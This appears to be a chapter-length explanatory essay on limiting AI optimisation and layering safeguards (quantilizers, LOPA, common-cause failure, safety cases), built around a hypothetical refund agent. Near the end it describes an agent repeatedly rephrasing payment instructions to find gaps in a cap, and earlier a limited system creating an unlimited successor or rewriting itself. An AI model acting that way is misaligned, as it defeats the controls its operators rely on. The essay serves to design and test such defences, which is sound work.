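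The comparison with doing nothing causes trouble when inaction is harmful. It also makes the agent reluctant to have large effects that its designers want, and a series of small changes may escape a penalty that would have prevented one big change. λ must be high enough for the penalty to affect the agent's behaviour but low enough that the agent still acts. The method has worked in simple computer games, where designers can easily define the actions and see every consequence, but this is much harder in a company's order system.

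### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method that needs no measure of harm. She called it a quantilizer and presented it at a workshop in 2016. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. A quantilizer needs a base distribution, a source of plans that people already trust, such as the plans that experienced employees would come up with. It works as follows:

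1. Take all the plans in the base distribution, weighted by how likely each one is.
2. Rank them by their score on the proxy.
3. Choose at random from the top fraction *q*, keeping the same weights.

With *q* at 100%, the system merely imitates the employees. As *q* shrinks towards zero, it turns into a maximiser that chooses the best-scoring plan in the distribution.

Restricting the choice to the top fraction *q* makes the plans in it more likely, but never by more than a factor of 1/*q*. This leads directly to Taylor's guarantee:

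expected cost ≤ expected cost of the base distribution ÷ *q*

Choosing from the top 10% multiplies the expected cost by at most 10, and choosing from the top 1% by at most 100. The guarantee holds for any kind of cost that cannot be negative, including harms the designers never thought of. MIRI reports that quantilizing is optimal among methods with such a guarantee.

Suppose that one plan in 10,000 is harmful and that a flaw in the proxy gives it the highest score. A maximiser will always pick it. The table shows the odds for a quantilizer, together with the average score of its choices if plans' scores follow a normal distribution:

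| Fraction *q* | Chance of the harmful plan in one choice | Chance of it at least once in 50 independent choices | Average score, in standard deviations above a typical plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 5% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 1% | 39% | 2.7 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 99% | 3.4 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 100% | 4.0 |

Each step down the table multiplies the risk in a single choice by ten, while the gain in score gets smaller. Going from imitation to the top 10% adds 1.8 standard deviations to the score, but going from there to the top 1% adds only 0.9. A cautious designer would probably stop at 10%.

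The 39% shows how a small risk grows with repetition. Harm that takes several steps is a greater problem. Suppose it requires three unusual actions in a row, each of which the employees would take one time in 1,000. They would take all three one time in a billion. If a quantilizer chooses each step separately from the top 1%, each action can become 100 times as likely, and the whole sequence a million times as likely, or one in 1,000. Choosing a complete three-step plan from the top 1% makes the sequence only 100 times as likely, or one in 10 million, but gives the system less room to improve each step. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

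The guarantee does cover the heavy-tailed errors that defeat a KL penalty, because a quantilizer limits how much each action's probability can rise, not just the average departure from the starting model. With *q* at 1%, the answer that the starting model wrote once in a million times would appear at most once in 10,000, however high its score.

Best-of-*n* selection has a similar guarantee, because no answer can become more than *n* times as likely as in the original model. Choosing the best of 100 plans would pick the harmful one about 1% of the time, almost exactly as often as a quantilizer with *q* set to 1%. A developer who keeps *n* small therefore already has much of this protection if the original model is trustworthy.

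### Is there a distribution to trust?

A quantilizer protects against harms that are rare in its base distribution, but it can make common ones much more frequent. About 0.5% of the refund agent's decisions are wrong payments. If the retailer used the agent's ordinary decisions as the base, and the people it wrongly paid gave the highest ratings, a quantilizer with *q* at 1% would make wrong payments in half of its decisions. With *q* at 10%, it would make them in 5% of its decisions, costing the retailer €40,000 a day instead of €4,000.

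The post *when to use quantilization* gives a reason to hope for better results. People who write an objective may forget some rare disasters, but they should remember the mistakes they often make themselves. On this view, the proxy penalises common errors, while the base distribution keeps rare ones unlikely. Before it starts to quantilize, the retailer should therefore change its proxy to subtract points for every refund that later turns out to be wrong.

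It is also unclear where the base should come from. A very accurate model of one employee might predict almost exactly what she would do, leaving nothing to choose from. Drawing on many employees adds some variety, but there is no record to draw on for tasks that no human has ever done, and these are the tasks for which people most want a powerful system. A language model can generate plausible plans for them, but its training has usually included some optimisation against a proxy, so its plans may already contain the flaws that the method is meant to avoid.

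Without some trusted starting point, though, no method can do well in general. Everitt and colleagues proved this for agents whose observed reward may differ from the true one. They imagine a household robot that gets the maximum reward for standing in the shower because the water short-circuits its sensor. The robot can't tell from its rewards alone whether the false reward is the one for standing in the shower or the one for baking cakes. If any reward could be wrong in any way, no agent can get its worst-case loss below half that of the worst possible agent. If false rewards are limited to a few situations, however, choosing at random among many high-reward situations is a sensible defence. This also indicates that quantilizing is worthwhile only when there are many good ways to do the task and only a few that merely look good.

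### Loss of performance and competition

All these methods give up some performance on the proxy, but this is often less of a competitive disadvantage than companies may fear. True performance falls beyond the peak of the over-optimisation curve, so a company that stops at the peak gives its customers better answers than a competitor that continues to a higher proxy score.

This reply fails if the harm falls on someone else or happens only rarely. The retailer pays for its agent's wrong refunds, so it has a reason to limit them. A trading firm whose algorithm makes a market crash slightly more likely bears only a small part of the cost, and it may earn more than its cautious rivals for years before anything goes wrong. In these cases, a limit on optimisation is unlikely to last unless a regulator or an industry body applies it to everyone. Such a rule would be hard to enforce, because an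 outsider can count a firm's orders much more easily than it can measure how hard an algorithm searches.

A designer can choose the fraction *q* to suit the task. *explained simply quantilizers* notes that a larger fraction makes the system safer but less effective, and a smaller one does the reverse. This flexibility is useful, but a manager under pressure can lower *q* a little at a time, making the system riskier, just as staff tend to raise a cap that delays their work.

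### Successors without limits

A limited system might also create an unlimited one. This is a serious objection to satisficers, because handing the task to a maximiser is a very effective way for a satisficer to reach its threshold. MIRI's reply is that a quantilizer would probably not do this, since building a maximiser would be very unusual under its base distribution. This reply is less convincing now than it was in 2015, because AI agents routinely start helper agents and write programs that optimise something. Handing over a task may therefore be quite ordinary in a distribution based on their behaviour. Designers would have to remove such plans from the base distribution or block them with limits on access.

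Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, found a related problem in agents that can rewrite themselves. If an agent chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong goal, its losses stay small, because it has no reason to change that goal. If it sometimes makes slightly worse choices than it could, its losses can grow exponentially. The agent values future rewards less than present ones, so a change that will do great damage much later looks like a small mistake today. After *t* steps, the worst-case loss is:

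ε ÷ γ^(*t* − 1)

Here ε is the largest mistake the agent can make in one step, measured by its value at the time, and γ is the factor by which it discounts each further step. With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the loss is under 0.03 after 100 steps, but after about 920 steps it reaches 100, the most the agent could have achieved.

Weakening an optimiser might therefore make its goals less stable. But Tětek and colleagues calculated a worst case, in which the agent can change itself in any way and nobody can correct it. They also did not study quantilizers. The obvious remedy is to keep the agent from changing its own code, settings and permissions, and to have a person approve any new version. Limiting both optimisation and access works better than limiting either alone, because each limit blocks a way around the other.

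### What people use and what remains theory

Developers routinely use KL penalties, early stopping and best-of-*n* selection with a modest *n* when they train or run language models. They sometimes leave out the KL penalty when a program can check every answer, as in mathematics, because the reward is then closer to the real goal, though a model can still learn to satisfy a faulty check. Constraints are also common in engineering and finance, where people can usually measure the quantity they want to limit, such as volts or dollars.

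Targets with two bounds are standard in control engineering, but their use to keep language models from excess has so far only been tested in small experiments, as have penalties for side effects. Quantilizers remain largely theoretical, as *explained simply quantilizers* also notes, mainly because nobody has a good general source of trusted plans.

The retailer could come close to one for the refund agent, because refunds are a familiar task with years of records. It could have the agent draft ten replies modelled on those of its most careful employees, discard any that break the refund policy, and send the one with the highest predicted rating. Any given reply would then be at most about ten times as likely to be sent as it would be if the agent picked at random from the drafts that passed. The agent would earn lower ratings than one that tried thousands of replies, but the retailer would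 have less reason to worry about how it earned them.

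## Combining the safeguards and testing that they work

The refund agent could now have a rate cap, an automatic stop and a reviewer who responds to alarms. Any of these may fail, but the retailer suffers the full loss from a runaway agent only if all three fail during the same fault. Chemical companies must also decide whether a plant has enough protection, and many use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), which several companies developed in the 1990s.

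### Layer-of-protection analysis

LOPA deals with one scenario at a time, consisting of a single cause and a single consequence. The analyst estimates how often the cause occurs and multiplies this by each layer's probability of failure on demand:

frequency of harm = frequency of fault × P₁ × P₂ × P₃

The company compares the result with the highest frequency it will tolerate. If the result is too high, it adds or improves a layer.

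Suppose the refund agent runs out of control once every two years. The cap fails 1 time in 100, the automatic stop 1 time in 50 and the reviewer 1 time in 2. If all three fail, the agent pays 2,000 refunds a minute and the retailer loses €2.4 million in 15 minutes. If the failures are independent, the frequency of this loss is:

0.5 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.00005 a year

This is about once in 20,000 years of operation. If the retailer tolerates such a loss once in 10,000 years, which is a strict standard for a financial loss, the design passes by a factor of two. That margin is thin, because LOPA gives only an order-of-magnitude estimate. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) makes this point about the method, which Bridges and Dowell helped invent. They were also the main authors on its first textbook.

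A layer counts only if it could prevent the harm by itself. It must be independent of the fault's cause and of the other layers, so that no single failure disables two of them. The company must maintain and test the layer and keep records that support the claimed probability. Bridges and colleagues complain that many companies pick a probability from a list without checking that it holds for their own equipment.

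They also count anything that could stop a layer working, including a bypass, as part of that layer. Several companies compared data on pressure relief valves and found that the valves themselves failed on 0.1% to 2% of demands. But in 1% to 4% of cases, someone had blocked the relief valve by leaving a neighbouring valve closed, despite its "keep open" tag. An industry guide therefore uses a failure rate of 1 in 10 for relief valves that can be blocked this way, until the site proves otherwise. The refund cap's 1 in 100 likewise has to include the chance that someone switched the cap off during a product recall and forgot to switch it back on.

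An analyst can also misjudge the consequences of a failure. In December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot in England, and the resulting explosions and fire engulfed 20 large tanks and cost about £1 billion. Before then, most analysts would have expected an overfilled petrol tank to cause, at worst, a pool of burning fuel beside it.

### What a human response is worth

*Control systems*, guidance from the UK's workplace safety regulator, HSE, assumes that an operator typically fails to take the right action 1 time in 10. A company may claim 1 in 100 at best, and only if it takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and monitors the results. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* holds an alarm and its operator to the same standard as an automatic safety system if a company claims that they reduce a risk more than tenfold. *Benchmarking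 Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some companies give alarms no credit for reducing risk, while others assume a hundredfold reduction.

Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs*, accept 1 in 10 without further calculation if:

- the operator has at least 15 minutes to notice the problem, work out what is wrong and act;
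- written instructions state when to respond and how;
- one person can carry out the response;
- that person can see whether it worked.

The person who responds to a fault must not be the one whose mistake started it. Bridges and colleagues also want the response to take no more than half the time between the start of the fault and the harm. The refund reviewer has 15 minutes before the loss reaches €2.4 million, so the response should take at most seven and a half minutes. That is too short to count the reviewer as a safeguard automatically, so the retailer would have to show by calculation or drills that the reviewer is reliable enough.

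Under their rules, a response that fails more than 1 time in 10 receives no credit, so a process engineer would leave this reviewer out of the calculation. The frequency of the full loss would then double to once in 10,000 years, which is exactly the retailer's limit.

### Common-cause failure

Suppose the cap and the stop read their settings from the same configuration file, and 10% of the cap's failures come from errors in that file which also disable the stop. When the cap fails, the chance that the stop fails too is then:

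0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.118

With independent safeguards it was 0.02. With the reviewer included again, the full loss occurs about 3 times in 10,000 years, which is six times as often as before and well above the limit. A better stop would hardly help, because the shared file alone would cause the full loss 2.5 times in 10,000 years even if the stop never failed for any other reason. To meet the limit, the retailer has to reduce the share of cap failures that also disable the stop from 10% to about 2%.

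Bridges and colleagues say that LOPA does not apply when layers share parts, and that the analyst should instead draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to the harm. They describe how some companies counted a shutdown system with two sensors and two valves as two separate systems to get a lower probability, although both depended on the same logic unit.

The remedy is to separate the layers' data, code and people. A draft paper by UKOPA (2008), an association of British pipeline operators, reproduces a recommendation made after Buncefield that overfill protection be physically and electrically separate from the system that measures the tank's level. Similarly, the refund agent's cap and stop could have separate settings, and the stop could count payments from the bank's records instead of the payment service's.

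Separate code protects against programming errors. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, massively overdosed six people (Leveson, *Medical Devices*). The manufacturer then added a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and shuts off the beam after one pulse. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes the circuit as independent protection against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. By contrast, HSE warns that identical processors that check each other are extremely vulnerable to common-cause failure.

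Different people should build the two safeguards, because an engineer who confuses euros with cents may make the same mistake in both. For the same reason, LOPA counts a shift or a maintenance crew only once in each scenario. The retailer should also update the cap and the stop on different days, so that it can discover a bad update before applying it to both.

### Three Mile Island

Operators who can switch off an automatic safeguard are not independent of it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, a relief valve opened as pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, then failed to close. Cooling water escaped for over two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed.

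A safety system automatically began pumping in water. But the operators had learned to watch the water level in one vessel, and it was rising, so they thought the cooling system was becoming too full. They cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the reactor's core was uncovered for long periods and was severely damaged. The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not reduced the flow.

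The control room made the mistake harder to discover. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and nothing separated the important ones from the rest. The printer that recorded them fell more than an hour behind. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit, even on ordinary days. The operators took eight minutes to notice that the emergency pumps, which should have supplied water to the steam generators, were running against closed valves. A maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that would have shown the valves were closed.

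In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators also interfered with the water injection. That reactor was at only 9% power, and the operators closed off the leak after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that made both reactors warned in an internal memo that the core might well have been damaged if the reactor had been at full power. Neither the company nor the regulator told other plants what their operators should do.

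Some of the plant's barriers did hold, and they retained almost all of the radioactive iodine that escaped from the fuel. Between 13 and 17 curies reached the environment, compared with 7.5 million that stayed in the cooling system.

The operators were meant to back up the automatic injection, but their misreading of the plant defeated both safeguards, because it led them to miss the leak and reduce the flow.

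### How safeguards weaken each other

Safeguards can undermine each other even if they share no parts. People are less careful when they know something else is also checking. One Therac-25 operator testified that she was taught in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

Suppose reviewers catch 40% of the refund agent's 50 daily errors and miss 30. The retailer then adds a monitor that catches half of all errors before the reviewers see them. If the reviewers still caught 40% of the remaining 25, only 15 errors would get through. But if they relaxed and caught just 10%, an average of 22.5 would get through. The monitor would still be worth having, but it would prevent only half as many errors as the retailer expected. An organisation should therefore measure each safeguard's performance with the others in place.

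One safeguard can also prevent another from detecting a fault. If the cap limits a runaway agent to 20 payments a minute, a stop that triggers at 100 completed payments a minute will never act. The agent could then lose the retailer €80,000 in 50 minutes. The stop should count attempted payments, including those the cap holds back.

False alarms cause harm more slowly. If the stop wrongly interrupts the agent during two product recalls, a manager may bypass it or raise its threshold from 100 payments a minute to 1,000, which would allow an unacceptable loss. HSE expects companies to control who can authorise such overrides and to record, monitor and review each one.

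### A test programme

At Three Mile Island, filters meant to trap iodine did not perform as designed, and the regulator had waived some of the tests that might have shown this. For the refund agent, a reasonable programme would be:

| Test | How often | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Proof test: send a false surge of 2,000 refunds a minute to a test account, with the cap and the stop each working alone | Every two months, and after any change | The cap lets through at most 20 a minute. The stop ends payments within five seconds of reaching its threshold. |
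| Fault injection: corrupt the settings, freeze a data feed, cut off the AI model during a task | Every three months, and before each new version | No single fault disables two safeguards or releases a wrong payment |
| Unannounced alarm drill with the staff on duty | Once a year for each person, on every shift | At least nine in ten people stop the agent within seven minutes |
| Restart test | Twice a year | The agent stays off until an authorised person resets it, and no payment goes out twice |
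| Review of overrides and limit changes | Every month | Each one has a named approver, a reason and an end date, and none has outlasted that date |

The retailer would run these alongside its seeded errors and stand-down drills. The two-month interval comes from HSE's rule of thumb that the time between proof tests should be about a tenth of the time between faults, or less. If a fault occurs every two years, tests should be no more than about ten weeks apart. HSE also wants tests to reproduce the conditions of a real emergency.

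Fault injection should include failures of the services around the agent. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, the model provider's content filter had crashed the agent in charge. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. If this happened during a refund, the software might approve a payment that the agent had not approved.

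Drills can be quick. Bridges and colleagues report tests at three chemical companies in which a supervisor gave a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm, then timed the response. Each test took less than 15 minutes. In 98 tests covering 12 alarms, every operator responded correctly within the time allowed, with average response times of two to seven minutes.

These results are encouraging but incomplete. Handing someone a card doesn't test whether they would notice the alarm, and a real emergency is more stressful. The companies also ran as few as five tests for some alarms. At the usual 95% confidence level, five successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 45%, and ruling out a rate above 10% takes 29 successes in a row. The 98 tests together easily rule out a rate above 10%, but only if operators respond equally well to different alarms, as the companies believe.

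Showing that the automatic stop fails less than 1 time in 50 would take 149 successful tests in a row. At one test every two months, that would take about 25 years, but the retailer could finish in five months by running an automated test every night. The tests would have to vary as much as real faults do.

### Records an assessor should ask for

An assessor can learn a lot from records that the organisation did not prepare for the assessment:

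| Record | Warning signs |
|---|---|
| Approval log | Reviewers accept nearly everything within seconds |
| Test results | No test since the last change, or the same part fails repeatedly |
| Overrides and bypasses | Temporary ones that are still in force months later |
| Changes to limits | Nearly all are increases, approved by people whom the limits slow down |
| Alarm log | Alarms that are always on, or that staff silence without acting |
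| Drill results | Only the day shift took part, or everyone knew the date |
| Settings of the live system | A safeguard in the documents is missing or switched off |
| Near-miss reports | Hardly any |

The last sign, a low number of near-miss reports, is easy to mistake for good news. Bridges and colleagues count a near miss whenever a fault reaches the last one or two layers, or when someone finds a layer broken. They think a company should receive 20 to 100 such reports for every actual loss, but estimate that the chemical industry receives about two. A company with so few reports has probably missed most of its warnings, and has little data to support its failure probabilities.

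### Safety cases

A safety case is a documented argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use under stated conditions. It divides a main claim into smaller ones and links each to evidence. The retailer might claim that a runaway agent will cause a €2.4 million loss less than once in 10,000 years. It would have to support the assumed fault rate with its incident log, the reliability of the cap and the stop with test results, and their independence with fault injection. Linking claims to evidence in this way exposes gaps, such as a claim of independence that has no evidence because nobody has tested what happens when the configuration file is wrong.

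Safety cases are common in nuclear power, and UL 4600, a US standard for self-driving vehicles, also calls for one. McDermid points out in the University of York's article that a person, often a regulator, has to accept or reject the case. AI regulators therefore need enough expertise to judge it.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a shorter document of this kind for AI agents at banks. Hsu is a former head of the agency that regulates US national banks. Each profile claims that one agent works reliably within a boundary with four parts:

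- how much the agent does without a person, on a scale of five levels;
- the setting in which it works;
- which kinds of action it may and may not take;
- which controls contain it.

Each part of the profile can fail a test. For example, the claim about the agent's autonomy fails if the logs show that people approve its requests by reflex. A failed safety requirement blocks the profile, even if the agent performs well on average. The profile also has an expiry date and a list of changes that void it, such as a new model or wider access. A bank can first assert the claim from its own records, then test it, and then have an independent assessor repeat the tests.

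Hsu and colleagues also apply the logic of common-cause failure to AI agents that share a platform. If a bank builds thousands of agents on one platform, a single bad entry in the platform's list of tools can affect all of them at once, and the error would not appear in any agent's own profile. They therefore want a separate profile for the platform. If its claim fails, the profile of every agent built on the platform becomes void. The proposal is a working draft, and they have not yet shown that such profiles predict which agents will fail.

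### Do failure probabilities make sense for learned systems?

Engineers estimate a relief valve's failure probability from experience with many similar valves. An AI model makes mistakes on certain kinds of input, so its failure rate depends on what people send it, and a fraudster who finds an input that works can keep using it. The rate may also change suddenly when the developer updates the model. Multiplying this rate by the other safeguards' failure probabilities would give a precise-looking answer with little evidence to support it.

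One response is not to count the model as a safeguard. HSE tells companies to treat the failure of an ordinary control system as something that could start an accident, and not to count the system as protection against one. It also regards any learning system that directly controls a process as novel, so the company has to assess that system's risks specifically. The retailer can likewise treat the agent as a source of faults and estimate failure probabilities only for the cap and the stop, which are simple enough to test thoroughly.

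The retailer still has to guess how often the agent will run out of control, but it can calculate how much the guess affects the risk. If the fault occurred every week instead of every two years, and the safeguards failed independently, the full loss would occur about once in 190 years instead of once in 20,000. If that is unacceptable, the retailer needs another layer or better evidence about the agent. When an AI monitor is one of the layers, the retailer should estimate its probability of failure from tests on fresh cases and discard the estimate whenever the monitor's or the agent's model changes.

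This reply works for accidents, but not for an agent that looks for ways around its safeguards. Suppose the cap works for 99% of the ways to phrase a payment instruction. An agent that phrases each one at random gets past it 1 time in 100, but an agent that keeps trying after each refusal has a 95% chance of finding a gap within 300 attempts. The cap's failures are no longer independent of the fault, because the agent causes both. The safety case for such an agent should rest on what the agent has no access to, and on tests in which people try hard to defeat the safeguards. Hsu and colleagues propose this kind of test for platforms, where a single successful attempt disproves the claim.
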